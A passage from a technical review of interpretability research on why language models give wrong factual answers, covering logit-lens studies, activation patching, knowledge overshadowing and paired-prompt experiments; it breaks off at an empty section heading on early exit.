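The division between relation and subject is also less clear in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attended only to the relation but raised the score of basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. Earlier heads had moved facts about the player to the words "plays the sport of". When the researchers blocked that transfer, the head raised the scores of the same set of sports for every player. A weak contribution from the subject could therefore begin with an earlier transfer between positions, before any head at the last position acts.

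Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, split the outputs of attention heads by the token position they came from, in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to tell five relations apart, using the heads' outputs just before the answer. The classifiers were about 90% accurate with the full outputs, but only about 65% accurate with the part from the subject's last token, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of the information about the relation therefore seems to come from elsewhere, as the additive account predicts. The 65% accuracy could mean that the question affects what the heads read from the subject, but the subject itself is also a clue to the relation, since only a person can have a child and only a country has a capital.

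### The country before the capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) describe a different process in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave models one solved example and then a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?", and decoded each layer with the logit lens. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, "Poland" ranked first from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" ranked first from layer 19 onwards.

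Merullo and colleagues compare this to applying a function. The model first brings the function's argument, Poland, to the last position. An MLP then adds a vector that turns the country into its capital. Their title refers to word2vec, an older method for representing words as vectors, in which subtracting "Poland" from "Warsaw" and adding "China" gives roughly "Beijing".

To test whether one vector works for many countries, they took an MLP's output from a run on a question about a capital. They then ran the model on meaningless text that repeated a few random words and a country, as in "table mug free China", so that it would predict "China" next, and replaced the MLP outputs in the last several layers with the vector. On average, the right capital rose from about tenth place to third, and it ranked first in 21.3% of cases. The corresponding vector for capitalising a word worked in 53.5%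 of cases, and the one for past tenses worked in 7.8%.

For about 37% of the countries, the vector had no real effect. Sometimes it produced another city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The researchers suspect that the model had only weak associations between some countries and their capitals. For Armenia, the vector seems to have been enough to produce a capital but not the right one. This resembles a sum to which the subject contributes too little, though it happened during an artificial intervention, not while a model was answering a question.

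Across the layers, the top prediction changes from "Poland", which isn't a capital, directly to the right answer, which doesn't look like gradual narrowing. But Merullo and colleagues tracked only the country and its capital, so other capitals may have risen at the same time. Their result is also compatible with Agarwal's. A state can carry the relation in a form that the logit lens doesn't show, and Agarwal's patches can't distinguish a late state that contains "Japan" from one that already contains "Tokyo", because both would lead to the same output.

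*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) found the same sequence in prompts without a solved example. In the smallest GPT-2, two attention heads moved the country to the last position, and the MLP in the next-to-last layer put the capital ahead. But one of the heads could also map countries directly to capitals, much like a subject head, so the two accounts probably describe routes that can operate side by side in one model.

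Lv and colleagues also give a reason for caution about the MLPs. When they decoded the decisive MLP's output on its own, the country and the capital both had a probability of about zero. The capital overtook the country only after the model added this output to the residual stream.

Merullo and colleagues saw the country-first pattern in models of up to 176 billion parameters, but they tested the vectors only in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, and for capitals the effect was much weaker in GPT-J. The pattern did not appear when the prompt already contained the answer, or for relations where several subjects can share an answer, such as a country's official language or a person's nationality. Many of the relations that Chughtai and colleagues studied are of this kind, including the sport someone plays, so the additive account may cover more facts. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*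 (2025) argues that vector arithmetic works only in the part of a model's state that represents meaning, because the rest holds details such as spelling.

The roles of attention heads and MLPs also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that attention contributes more than the MLPs to fact recall in Qwen-based models, unlike in GPT-style ones. Most of the detailed evidence comes from single-sentence prompts and from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which are old and small by current standards. A current model with a long prompt may have many more places to copy a fact from, and more layers in which to combine it with the question.

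## Missing knowledge or failed selection: a test on three models

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, studied facts that models got wrong, whereas the account of recall as a sum comes from facts they got right. For each error, they checked whether the right answer had ever become readable at the subject. In two of the three models it usually had, so they attributed those models' errors to the later steps that should have selected it. This is the most direct evidence for a failed late choice, but its strength depends heavily on how the check works.

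### How the study sorts errors

The queries came from ParaRel, a collection of facts written as sentences with the last word missing, such as "Honda RA272 is produced by". The researchers kept only relations with one right answer per subject, including manufacturers, record labels, native languages and capitals, which left about 80,000 queries. They gave these to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, to Pythia-6.9B and to GPT-J. Only tokens starting with a capital letter counted as answers. The researchers counted an error when the most likely of these tokens didn't begin the right answer.

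The test builds on the steps that Geva and colleagues described, in which early MLPs enrich the subject with facts and later attention heads extract the answer. Yu and colleagues used the logit lens to decode each layer's MLP output on its own at the subject's last token, and recorded the right answer's best rank across layers. If that rank was in the top 1% of the vocabulary, they classed the error as a selection failure, meaning the model failed to extract the answer. Otherwise, they classed it as missing knowledge. The right answer also reached the top 1% in the great majority of queries that the models answered correctly.

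| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from missing knowledge | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors from failed selection | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge than the other two models. They also measured how strongly the attention outputs at the last position favoured the right answer over 100 other tokens that ranked highly at the subject. The preference was weaker in both kinds of error than in correct answers. But attention supplies much of an answer's score, so a weaker preference is likely in almost any error and can't show where the error began.

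### What the 1% threshold lets through

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the top 1% contains 320. The right answer also gets 32 chances to reach it, one per layer. If the layers were independent, a random token would pass with probability

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.275

The same calculation gives about 24.5% for GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The real figures are probably lower because neighbouring layers tend to produce similar outputs.

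It's possible to estimate how much this could matter. Suppose the right answer was really available in a share x of the errors, and passed by chance, with probability c, in the rest. The share that passes would be

share that passes = x + (1 − x) · c

If the layers are independent, x is about 70% for Llama-2, 58% for Pythia and 11% for GPT-J. So chance alone wouldn't overturn the result for Llama-2 or Pythia, but it could explain about two thirds of GPT-J's selection failures.

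A bigger problem is that right answers aren't random tokens. In one query about a country of origin, the right answer was Sweden and Llama-2 answered France. There are about 200 countries, so if an MLP raised all of them, nearly every one could fit into the top 320. Sweden would then pass the test even if nothing in the state distinguished it from Norway. A right answer can therefore pass when the category mass C is high but the instance share s is low, which is also what happens if the model never retrieved the fact.

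A fairer test would compare the right answer with other members of the relation set. If Norway and Denmark passed the threshold as often as Sweden, it would mostly be detecting countries. Yu and colleagues did not make this comparison. They also did not check whether the wrong answers belonged to the right category, so their percentages can't show how many errors were of the same kind as answering "Sydney".

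The test can also miss knowledge the model has. Lv and colleagues found that an MLP's output can contribute to the right answer even when decoding that output on its own doesn't reveal the answer. Geva and colleagues' experiment found that attention can extract answers that rank low at the subject.

The six examples in the paper, all from Llama-2, show how varied the errors are:

| Prompt | Answer given | Right answer in the dataset | Class |
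|---|---|---|---|
| Korrespodent is formed in | April | Ukraine | Missing knowledge |
| Mantecadas, that was created in | Japan | Spain | Missing knowledge |
| Asprey's headquarters are in | New | London | Missing knowledge |
| Vladmir Nabokov was born in | Russia | Germany | Failed selection |
| Anti Cimex, developed in | France | Sweden | Failed selection |
| Darrell Nulisch originates from | Chicago | Dallas | Failed selection |

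Japan and France are both countries, so a model can give an answer of the right category in either class. "April" isn't a country, but it is a reasonable way to continue the sentence. Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model's answer in that example was correct and the error is in the dataset.

Yu and colleagues also note that in many selection failures the model seemed to ignore the relation. It answered with something closely associated with the subject, and sometimes repeated the subject itself. The Sydney hypothesis concerns nearly the opposite error, a wrong answer from the right category.

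### Patching, associations and repair

To check that the parts they blamed really affect the output, the researchers gave each error a score:

y = log( probability of the wrong answer ÷ probability of the right answer )

They then used three runs:

1. The first run processed the query as usual, with y above zero.
2. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's embedding (its vector before the first layer) and kept only noise that lowered y.
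3. In the third, they moved a single MLP or attention output from one of these runs into the other and measured the change in y. The paper describes this swap in both directions, so it isn't clear which run received the state.

The largest effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject for missing-knowledge errors, and from upper-layer attention at the last position for selection failures. This suggests that the two groups really differ, because the rule used to sort the errors did not use attention outputs.

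But it's less clear that selection failures occur because attention loses the right answer. Random noise can't add the fact that Darrell Nulisch comes from Dallas. It can only disrupt information already in the model, including whatever favours Chicago. On average, the noise lowered y from 11.7 to 2.3, which still left the wrong answer about ten times as likely as the right one. The patches may therefore show how support for the wrong answer reaches the last position.

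The association strengths point the same way. Yu and colleagues measured how closely the subject's embedding matched those of the right and wrong answers. They averaged the results over the three models:

| | Missing knowledge | Failed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association with the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Noise samples that did not make the model prefer the right answer | 86% | 45% |
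| Entropy of the prediction (higher means less certain) | 4.54 | 4.76 |

In selection failures, the subject was strongly associated with the wrong answer even before the first layer. The researchers think the model fails to offset this early association, which would fit the rival explanation that the wrong answer leads from early on. However, the wrong answer also had the stronger association in missing-knowledge errors, and by a larger ratio, so the early association doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of error.

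Noise also changed the wrong answer more easily in selection failures. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the model was close to giving the right answer. But noise could also have this effect by destroying information about the subject that the wrong answer depended on.

The paper's text says that models are less certain when they lack the knowledge, but its table shows lower entropy, meaning greater certainty, for these errors than for the other kind. The difference is small, and either the text or the table must be wrong, so entropy can't support the division into two kinds of error.

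Finally, the team tried to repair the models by fine-tuning. They trained each model on questions it had answered wrongly, adding two terms to the usual training loss:

added loss = − Σ log p_MLP(right) − Σ log[ p_attention(right) ÷ p_attention(wrong) ]

Both sums run over layers 20 to 25, and each p is a probability obtained by applying the logit lens to an MLP or attention output. The first term increases when MLPs raise the probability of the right answer, and the second increases when attention outputs give the right answer more probability relative to the wrong one.

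The researchers then tested the models on paraphrases of the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-2 answered 47.6% correctly with the method and 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-J answered 43.8% correctly with the method and 34.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The models also kept about 90% or more of the answers they already got right. The method generally did as well as or better than the alternatives, which included DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts late and early layers.

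The result is useful, but the training supplied the right answers, so the models may simply have learned facts they lacked. The repair also changed both MLPs and attention in the same layers for every error. A better test of the two causes would be to repair only attention and check whether this mainly fixed the selection failures.

### Other ways to separate the two causes

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors with a causal test, blocking attention to the subject and measuring how much the output changed. If the output changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. One possible example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". Obama has strong links to Chicago, but he was born in Honolulu.

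Only 1,406 of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 errors (16%) were of this kind, and Mistral-7B's share was 14%. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 78% of selection failures in Llama-2, because the two tests measure different things. Cheang and colleagues tested whether the answer given depended on the subject, while Yu and colleagues tested whether the right answer was readable there. The threshold was also high, because it was the average for correct answers, and some correct answers must fall below that. The remaining 84% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors therefore can't all be counted as missing knowledge.

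The associated errors arose through much the same internal route as correct recall. Early layers built up a state for the subject with about the same strength, and attention copied information from it to the last position. An error like Chicago may therefore come from the usual process retrieving the wrong fact, without any faulty component, which would make it hard to say which step failed.

Neither test shows whether the model had information that singled out the right answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Cueing as a Behavioral Probe of Recall Failures in LLMs*, tried to find out by giving 16 open models the first token of the right answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on multi-token answers. But the first token is a strong hint, and a model that knows only that the answer is an Olympic host city may be able to guess Paris from "P".

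To control for this, the team paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped their first tokens. They chose pairs in which the model had given the right and wrong starts similar probabilities, and used only questions where the right start wasn't among the model's main candidates. Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

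So models hold some information about the particular answer for at least some of the questions they get wrong. This evidence is limited because types such as "location" are broader than a relation set. Models were also usually more confident when continuing their own preferred start than when continuing the right one, so the right answer, if it was available, was often the weaker candidate.

Missing knowledge is probably less common in current models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that originally preceded it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But when asked about the facts in four different ways, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts without reasoning first, and 11% to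 12% with reasoning.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor recalled fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But a model may store a fact in its weights and still not retrieve it during the run that produces an error, so these results can't distinguish failed retrieval from failed selection.

### Choosing between a currency and a nationality

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, followed a single error in more detail. Working mainly with GPT-2 models, they removed connections between heads and MLPs one at a time and kept those that affected the answer. The remaining connections formed a circuit, the part of the network that mattered most for a given fact.

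For the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" built up before layer 15. An attention head in that layer then passed "Malaysian" from the subject to the last position. The right answer, "Ringgit", rose again in layers 20 to 22, but not enough to become the top prediction.

This looks like a failed choice between two available answers, though not between two currencies, because "Malaysian" isn't a currency. A fact about the subject outweighed the category, much as with the "basketball" head in Chughtai and colleagues' study. In an additive account, the subject contributed too much relative to the relation.

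"Malaysian" might not be an error, because it could have been the start of "Malaysian ringgit", the currency's full English name. A score based on the next token doesn't distinguish that from a wrong answer.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) give an example where both candidates are in the right category. A model had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue, and the second rules out Clapton, but the model chose him. Tong and colleagues suspect that the model associated the record label more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart.

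Their explanation treats the choice as a competition between two associations, which they call keys. Under some simplifying assumptions,

odds of the right answer ∝ (frequency of the right key ÷ frequency of the wrong key) × (fit of the right key to the prompt ÷ fit of the wrong key to the prompt)

A model can therefore give a wrong answer because that answer's association is more common in the training data, because the prompt's wording favors it, or both. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a similar process in theory, in which frequent patterns act as shortcuts to a wrong answer.

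To test the effect of frequency, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three models on facts about them. They varied how often one of the facts appeared. As that fact became more common, all three models shifted towards the person it favoured. In Ministral-3, the average difference in preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564, while in Llama-3.2 it rose only from 0.002 to 0.064.

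But strong associations can't explain errors by themselves. For real scientists, they were about as strong when the model answered correctly as when it did not. The keywords in a pair pulled towards different answers in 19.3% of pairs for errors, compared with 13.7% for correct answers. A strong association can just as well support the right answer, so the outcome seems to depend on the balance between associations.

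### When a common association masks a rarer one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call one form of this competition knowledge overshadowing. A prompt contains several conditions, and the model answers as if one of them were missing:

p(answer | all conditions) ≈ p(answer | the dominant conditions)

When the team asked the open model Olmo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The team searched Olmo's training data and counted 431 mentions that matched male AI scientists and none that matched female ones.

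They then fine-tuned five models on invented facts, making one kind of fact 10 to 100 times as common as another. To measure overshadowing, they divided two probabilities:

R = p(common answer | rare prompt) ÷ p(common answer | common prompt)

When Llama-2-7B had to say where an event took place, R rose from 51% at a ratio of 10 to 1 to 74% at 100 to 1. R rose with the ratio in all the models and tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, later found that R grows roughly in line with the logarithm of this ratio. R also grew with model size and with the length of the text the two prompts share relative to the few words that distinguish them.

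The kind of error depends on which condition the model neglects. In an example from the 2025 paper, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un. "North Korea" has overshadowed "singer", so the answer is outside the category. If a model instead neglects the subject, it may give a common member of the right category, such as London as the capital of Germany. When the question is about the capital of Australia, the neglected word could be "capital", which is the only one that points to Canberra.

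Overshadowing can therefore cause errors inside or outside the category. But a high R doesn't prove that the model knew the rarer fact. It may never have learned that fact, in which case the common answer didn't mask anything.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked overshadowing in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters as they trained on sequences of random tokens. Each prompt had four shared tokens and one that determined the answer. Early in training, R often rose to nearly 100%, so the models gave the common answer to almost every rare prompt. R later fell to zero as the models learned the rare facts. Larger models reached the peak sooner but recovered faster, so how much a large model overshadows may depend on when training stops.

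The researchers attribute the pattern to the training loss. Common facts account for most of the loss at first, so the model mostly learns those. Once it has learned them, rare facts make up a larger share of the remaining loss, and the model starts to learn them too. On this account, much of the early overshadowing looks like missing knowledge.

They also traced circuits in these models by estimating how much each connection raised the rare answer's score relative to the common one's. When overshadowing fell, the circuits gained attention heads that put more than 20% of their attention on the distinguishing token, which is more than an even share in a five-token prompt. When overshadowing increased, some of these heads dropped out. In one model, the rare answer overtook the common one at layer 5, where a head attended strongly to the distinguishing token and passed information to the MLP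 in the same layer. The MLP helped raise the rare answer's score and slow the growth of the common one's.

The outcome depends on how much the attention heads copy from the distinguishing token, which fits the additive account of recall better than an account in which a separate stage compares finished candidate answers.

One result does suggest that a right answer can be present but masked. The team fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on invented facts and picked a prompt to which it still gave the common answer. They then searched for the set of connections that most favoured the rare answer and removed the rest. The model gave the rare answer without any further training, so the fact must have been in the model in some form. But because the search favoured this answer, it remains uncertain whether the removed connections normally suppress it.

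## Facts a model gets right in one wording and wrong in another

A simpler way to test whether a model has learned a fact is to ask for it again in different words. If the model answers "Canberra" to one prompt about Australia's capital and "Sydney" to another, it has probably learned the fact, and something about the second prompt must have led to the error.

Models often answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, after checking that each paraphrase asked for the same thing. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about five percentage points. But for up to 23% of the questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across wordings, and for up to 47%, the verdicts were not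 the same for every wording. The verdicts on factual questions included "not attempted", so some of the changes were between a wrong answer and a refusal.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons. The two results are compatible because they compared overall performance, where gains on some facts can cancel losses on others. Reversing a question did affect recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when it asked for the subject instead.

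### The same fact in two runs

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, compared what happens inside a model when one wording of a question leads to a right answer and another leads to a wrong one. They took facts from CounterFact, a collection of subject–relation–answer triples, and wrote three or four prompts for each relation, such as "The capital city of … is" and "What is …'s capital city? It is" for capitals. They ran more than 30,000 prompts, mainly through the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-chat, and counted a response as right if the correct answer appeared in its first ten tokens.

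They then paired a successful run with a failing run on the same fact and followed three things through the layers at the last position of the prompt:

- the right answer in the successful run
- the right answer in the failing run
- the wrong answer in the failing run.

Both runs have the same subject, relation and answer, and the fact occurred the same number of times in training. Comparisons of right and wrong answers to different questions lack this control. But the paired design doesn't prove that the model had stored every fact, since a model that gets four tries at naming a continent will sometimes be right by chance.

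One pair of prompts concerns Isaac Barrow, a seventeenth-century mathematician. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but it continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information". On the second prompt, the probability of "mathematics" stayed low in every layer with both the logit lens and the tuned lens.

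This error differs from the Sydney error because the model didn't name a wrong field. The words "in the field of" almost have to be followed by a field, while "It is" can be followed by many other things. So the two prompts probably differed in the category mass C as well as in the instance share s.

Jiang and colleagues sorted a sample of errors by hand and found 109 wrong entities, 38 expressions of uncertainty and 57 irrelevant answers. These counts add up to 204, although they give the sample size as 200. The proportions were similar for well-known and obscure subjects. A failed late choice could explain only the wrong entities, which are about half of these errors at most. It may explain fewer, because some of the wrong entities may not belong to the relation set, and the researchers did not report how many did.

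### How close the right answer came

Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to check how often each token ranked first or in the top five before the last layer. They describe taking the highest share at any layer for each relation, then averaging these shares over the relations.

| | Ranked first | Ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, successful runs | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Right answer, failing runs | 31.3% | 56.7% |
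| Wrong answer, failing runs | 68.0% | 92.7% |

The share of runs in which a token ranked first at any layer could be higher, since different runs can peak at different layers.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors occur because the model fails to extract the fact. In roughly four out of ten failing runs, the right answer did not reach the top five even at the best layer. That fits the rival explanation that the model never retrieved the fact for this wording, although the logit lens can miss information that a hidden state contains.

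In about three out of ten cases, the right answer ranked first at some point but was later overtaken, which fits the explanation that the model retrieves the fact and then overwrites it. In the remaining quarter or so, the right answer was among the top five but did not rank first. These cases look most like a failed choice among candidates. The proportions are rough because the two columns may come from different layers.

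A right answer can rank highly just because its whole category does, which is also a problem with Yu and colleagues' 1% threshold. Ruscio and Thompson guard against this by comparing the right answer with up to eight other answers to the same relation. With the logit lens, the right answer ranked above the others in the middle layers in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model, compared with about 11% for a random choice among nine answers.

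This supports the idea that some failing runs contain information about the particular answer. But when Ruscio and Thompson decoded the states in two other ways, they often got different failures. Only 10% to 16% passed with all three methods.

### When the wrong answer appeared

When the wrong answers became visible depended heavily on the lens. With the tuned lens, right answers in successful runs mostly emerged around layer 20, but wrong answers were visible before that, often from the earliest layers. With the logit lens, wrong answers became visible only in the last two layers, later than right ones.

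Jiang and colleagues explain both patterns with what they call an information extraction point. In a successful run, the model retrieves the fact around layer 20 and then converts it into a form that the output matrix can decode. In a failing run, the model guesses early, skips the extraction and carries the guess to the final layers, which then have to convert it. The probability of the wrong answer therefore lacks the steep rise in the middle-to-late layers that is typical of a right answer.

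If this is correct, it favours the explanation that the wrong answer leads from early on. It would also fit a model that never retrieved the fact and kept its default guess. The main hypothesis instead predicts that the model narrows to the category normally and only then fails to choose the right instance, so the particular wrong answer should not be settled from the start.

But the early guesses may have little to do with wrong entities. The average curves combine all three kinds of error, and an evasive answer often begins with a common word. In the Barrow example, the wrong token was "not", which is likely after "It is" whatever the subject. The tuned lens tends to show common words in early layers anyway. An answer that names the wrong city might have a quite different curve.

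The late appearance of tokens in the logit lens doesn't establish a late choice. The same tokens appear many layers earlier in the tuned lens, so the logit lens may only show when it can decode the state. To settle the question, researchers would need separate curves for wrong entities and the average curve for other members of the relation set.

### Late MLPs and the right answer

Some failing runs retrieved the right answer for a while. In one example, its probability around layer 20 was comparable to that in the successful run but fell in later layers. To find which parts of the model caused this, Jiang and colleagues measured how much each attention and MLP output added to the scores of the three tokens.

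In successful runs, attention and MLPs contributed about equally to the right answer, mostly around layer 20. In failing runs, some support for the right answer also appeared there, but MLPs near the end of the network lowered the right answer's score and raised the wrong answer's. Attention in those late layers had less effect.

This is the study's best evidence for overwriting, although the late MLPs may not have suppressed the right answer in particular. If they lower the score of every field of study by the same amount while raising "not", C falls but the share of "mathematics" among those fields doesn't change. Nearly half the errors in the hand-sorted sample were evasive or irrelevant, so the late MLPs may often have suppressed the whole category. To explain a wrong entity by overwriting, the study would need to show that the right answer's score fell more than its competitors' scores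 did.

The researchers also set attention and MLP outputs to zero, one position and layer at a time, for more than 200 pairs of runs. Removing what the model computed at the subject in the first half of the network clearly affected the output in successful runs but had very little effect in failing ones. The wrong answer therefore seems to have depended less on the subject, as it would if the subject contributed too little to the sum of scores and a default answer scored highest. Jiang and colleagues suspect that poor processing of the subject in early layers leads to poor extraction later, and that the late MLPs then favour the competing answer. If so, the late suppression results partly from an earlier fault.

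### Moving states from the successful wording

With paired prompts, researchers can also test directly where the failure begins by patching from the successful run into the failing one. Ruscio and Thompson did this in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They varied only the format and instructions around a question, for example "Question: … Answer:" or "Q: … A:", and found 18 to 45 usable pairs per model.

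They first replaced the residual stream at the last position just before the final quarter of the layers. The first token of the right answer then won in 56% to 89% of the failing runs. When the replacement state came from a successful run on a different fact, that token won in at most 12%, so the effect was specific to the fact.

In most cases, then, the late layers could produce the right answer when given a suitable state, which is evidence against a fault that lies only in those layers. It doesn't show that the late layers can choose between candidates. The patched state may already have contained the choice, since Rana's results suggest that the answer is usually identifiable before the final quarter of the network.

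Replacing only the outputs of the late MLPs also worked, in 50% to 90% of cases, compared with at most 10% for a different fact. But the MLPs in a successful run receive a better input, and that alone may explain their better outputs. Late attention had a less consistent effect. These results are compatible with Jiang and colleagues' account of late suppression but don't confirm it, because the patch both adds support for the right answer and removes whatever worked against it.

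Patching the middle of the network corrected 39% to 74% of the failures, about as many as patching the late MLPs did in several models. An earlier version of the study located the effect in the late layers, but Ruscio and Thompson dropped that conclusion after replacing an approximate calculation with actual runs of the patched network.

Neither study patched only the early state at the subject, which would be the best test for missing retrieval.

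### A classifier that uses the curves

Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect errors from the shape of the curves. For each answer, they recorded the probability of its first token at every layer and gave the list to a support vector machine, a standard method for dividing examples into two classes. The classifier doesn't need to know the right answer, only which token the model chose. These were its accuracies:

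| Model | Both lenses | Tuned lens only | Logit lens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 87.9% | 85.4% | 83.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 87.8% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.5% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82.2% | 76.4% | 82.4% |

Using both lenses helped in three of the four models. The curves clearly contain information about errors, but the test was easy. The researchers shuffled all the curves, trained the classifier on 80% and tested it on the other 20%. The same relations and prompt templates therefore appeared in both sets, and different wordings of the same fact could have too.

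A classifier can do well on such a split by learning that a certain template often fails, or that answers starting with "not" count as errors. Its score therefore doesn't show whether it would work on a new relation or a new wording. To test this, researchers would have to keep whole relations, templates and subjects out of the training data. They would also need to report the results for wrong entities separately, since an evasive answer is easy to recognise without looking inside the model. The paper doesn't give the proportion of right and wrong answers in the test data, so it's hard to tell how much 88% improves on guessing.

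The classifier may also be measuring little more than the model's confidence. The last points on each curve are close to the final probability the model gave its answer, and Jiang and colleagues note that wrong answers did not reach especially high probabilities at those points. They did not compare the classifier with one that used only the final probability.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared right and wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token. With the logit lens, both kinds settled on their final token only in about the last 15% of the layers, and their average curves largely overlapped. When final confidence was equally high, they found no early sign of an error. A classifier could still detect differences that the averages hide, and the researchers did not use the tuned lens.

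Confident errors also become more common when a base model is trained into an assistant. Across five pairs of models, Huang and colleagues found such errors on 0.2% to 0.5% of questions before this training and on 2.5% to 9.3% afterwards. In more than a third of the confident errors they examined, the right answer's first token ranked below fiftieth, which looks more like missing or unretrieved knowledge than a close choice between the right answer and a wrong one. However, the questions were not limited to facts that the model could recall in another wording, so they probably include more cases of missing knowledge than Jiang and colleagues' data.

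### Two similar scientists

The models in Jiang and colleagues' study are now old, but newer ones also fail to use facts they can give when asked directly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested this in July 2026 using pairs of scientists with similar careers. The researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia, removed the names and used a text-embedding model to find the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both people and added one fact that ruled out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

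One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the right answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. They ran four models with two levels of reasoning each, without web search:

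| Model and reasoning | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles supplied | Errors when both separate answers were right | Share of errors with both separate answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, none | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
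| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

Gemini's low error rates call for some caution because it helped to write the questions.

Lucky guesses probably explain only a small part of the last column. The separate questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model guessing at random would get both wrong as often as it got both right, and models got both wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors in any setting.

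These errors resemble the Sydney error in that the category is already settled. Both options are scientists named in the prompt, so the model only has to choose the right one. If a model has learned both deciding facts and still answers "Einstein", it seems to have failed at that choice.

The results fit a failure of retrieval just as well. When the model answers a separate question, the wording points it directly to Einstein and the Nobel Prize. In the main question, the model has to retrieve the prize for each candidate without being asked to. Supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors, so the models could usually choose correctly once the facts were in the prompt. More reasoning also helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, perhaps because it let them write the facts down before choosing. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 and did not improve Gemini's results.

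When a model got just one of the separate questions wrong, it was more likely to get the main question wrong if it had missed the fact that ruled out the wrong person than if it had missed the fact about the right person. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rates were 46% and 32%. The first rate was higher in all eight settings. This makes sense if the description supports both names and only the deciding fact counts against one of them.

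The researchers attribute the errors to strong associations that outweigh the deciding fact, but they had no access to the models' internal states or training data. They did test whether the models preferred famous people, measuring fame by the length of each scientist's Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest, so a general preference for well-known names can't explain the results. The researchers suspect narrower associations between a particular person and a particular award, institution or field.

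## Correct answers lost or gained in the last layers

If an error arises in a model's last layers, stopping before them should sometimes give the right answer. Jiang and colleagues found that late MLPs lowered the right answer's score in some failing runs, so an earlier prediction might have been correct. Researchers can test this with early exit, which uses the prediction at an intermediate layer as the output.

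### Stopping when the model is confident

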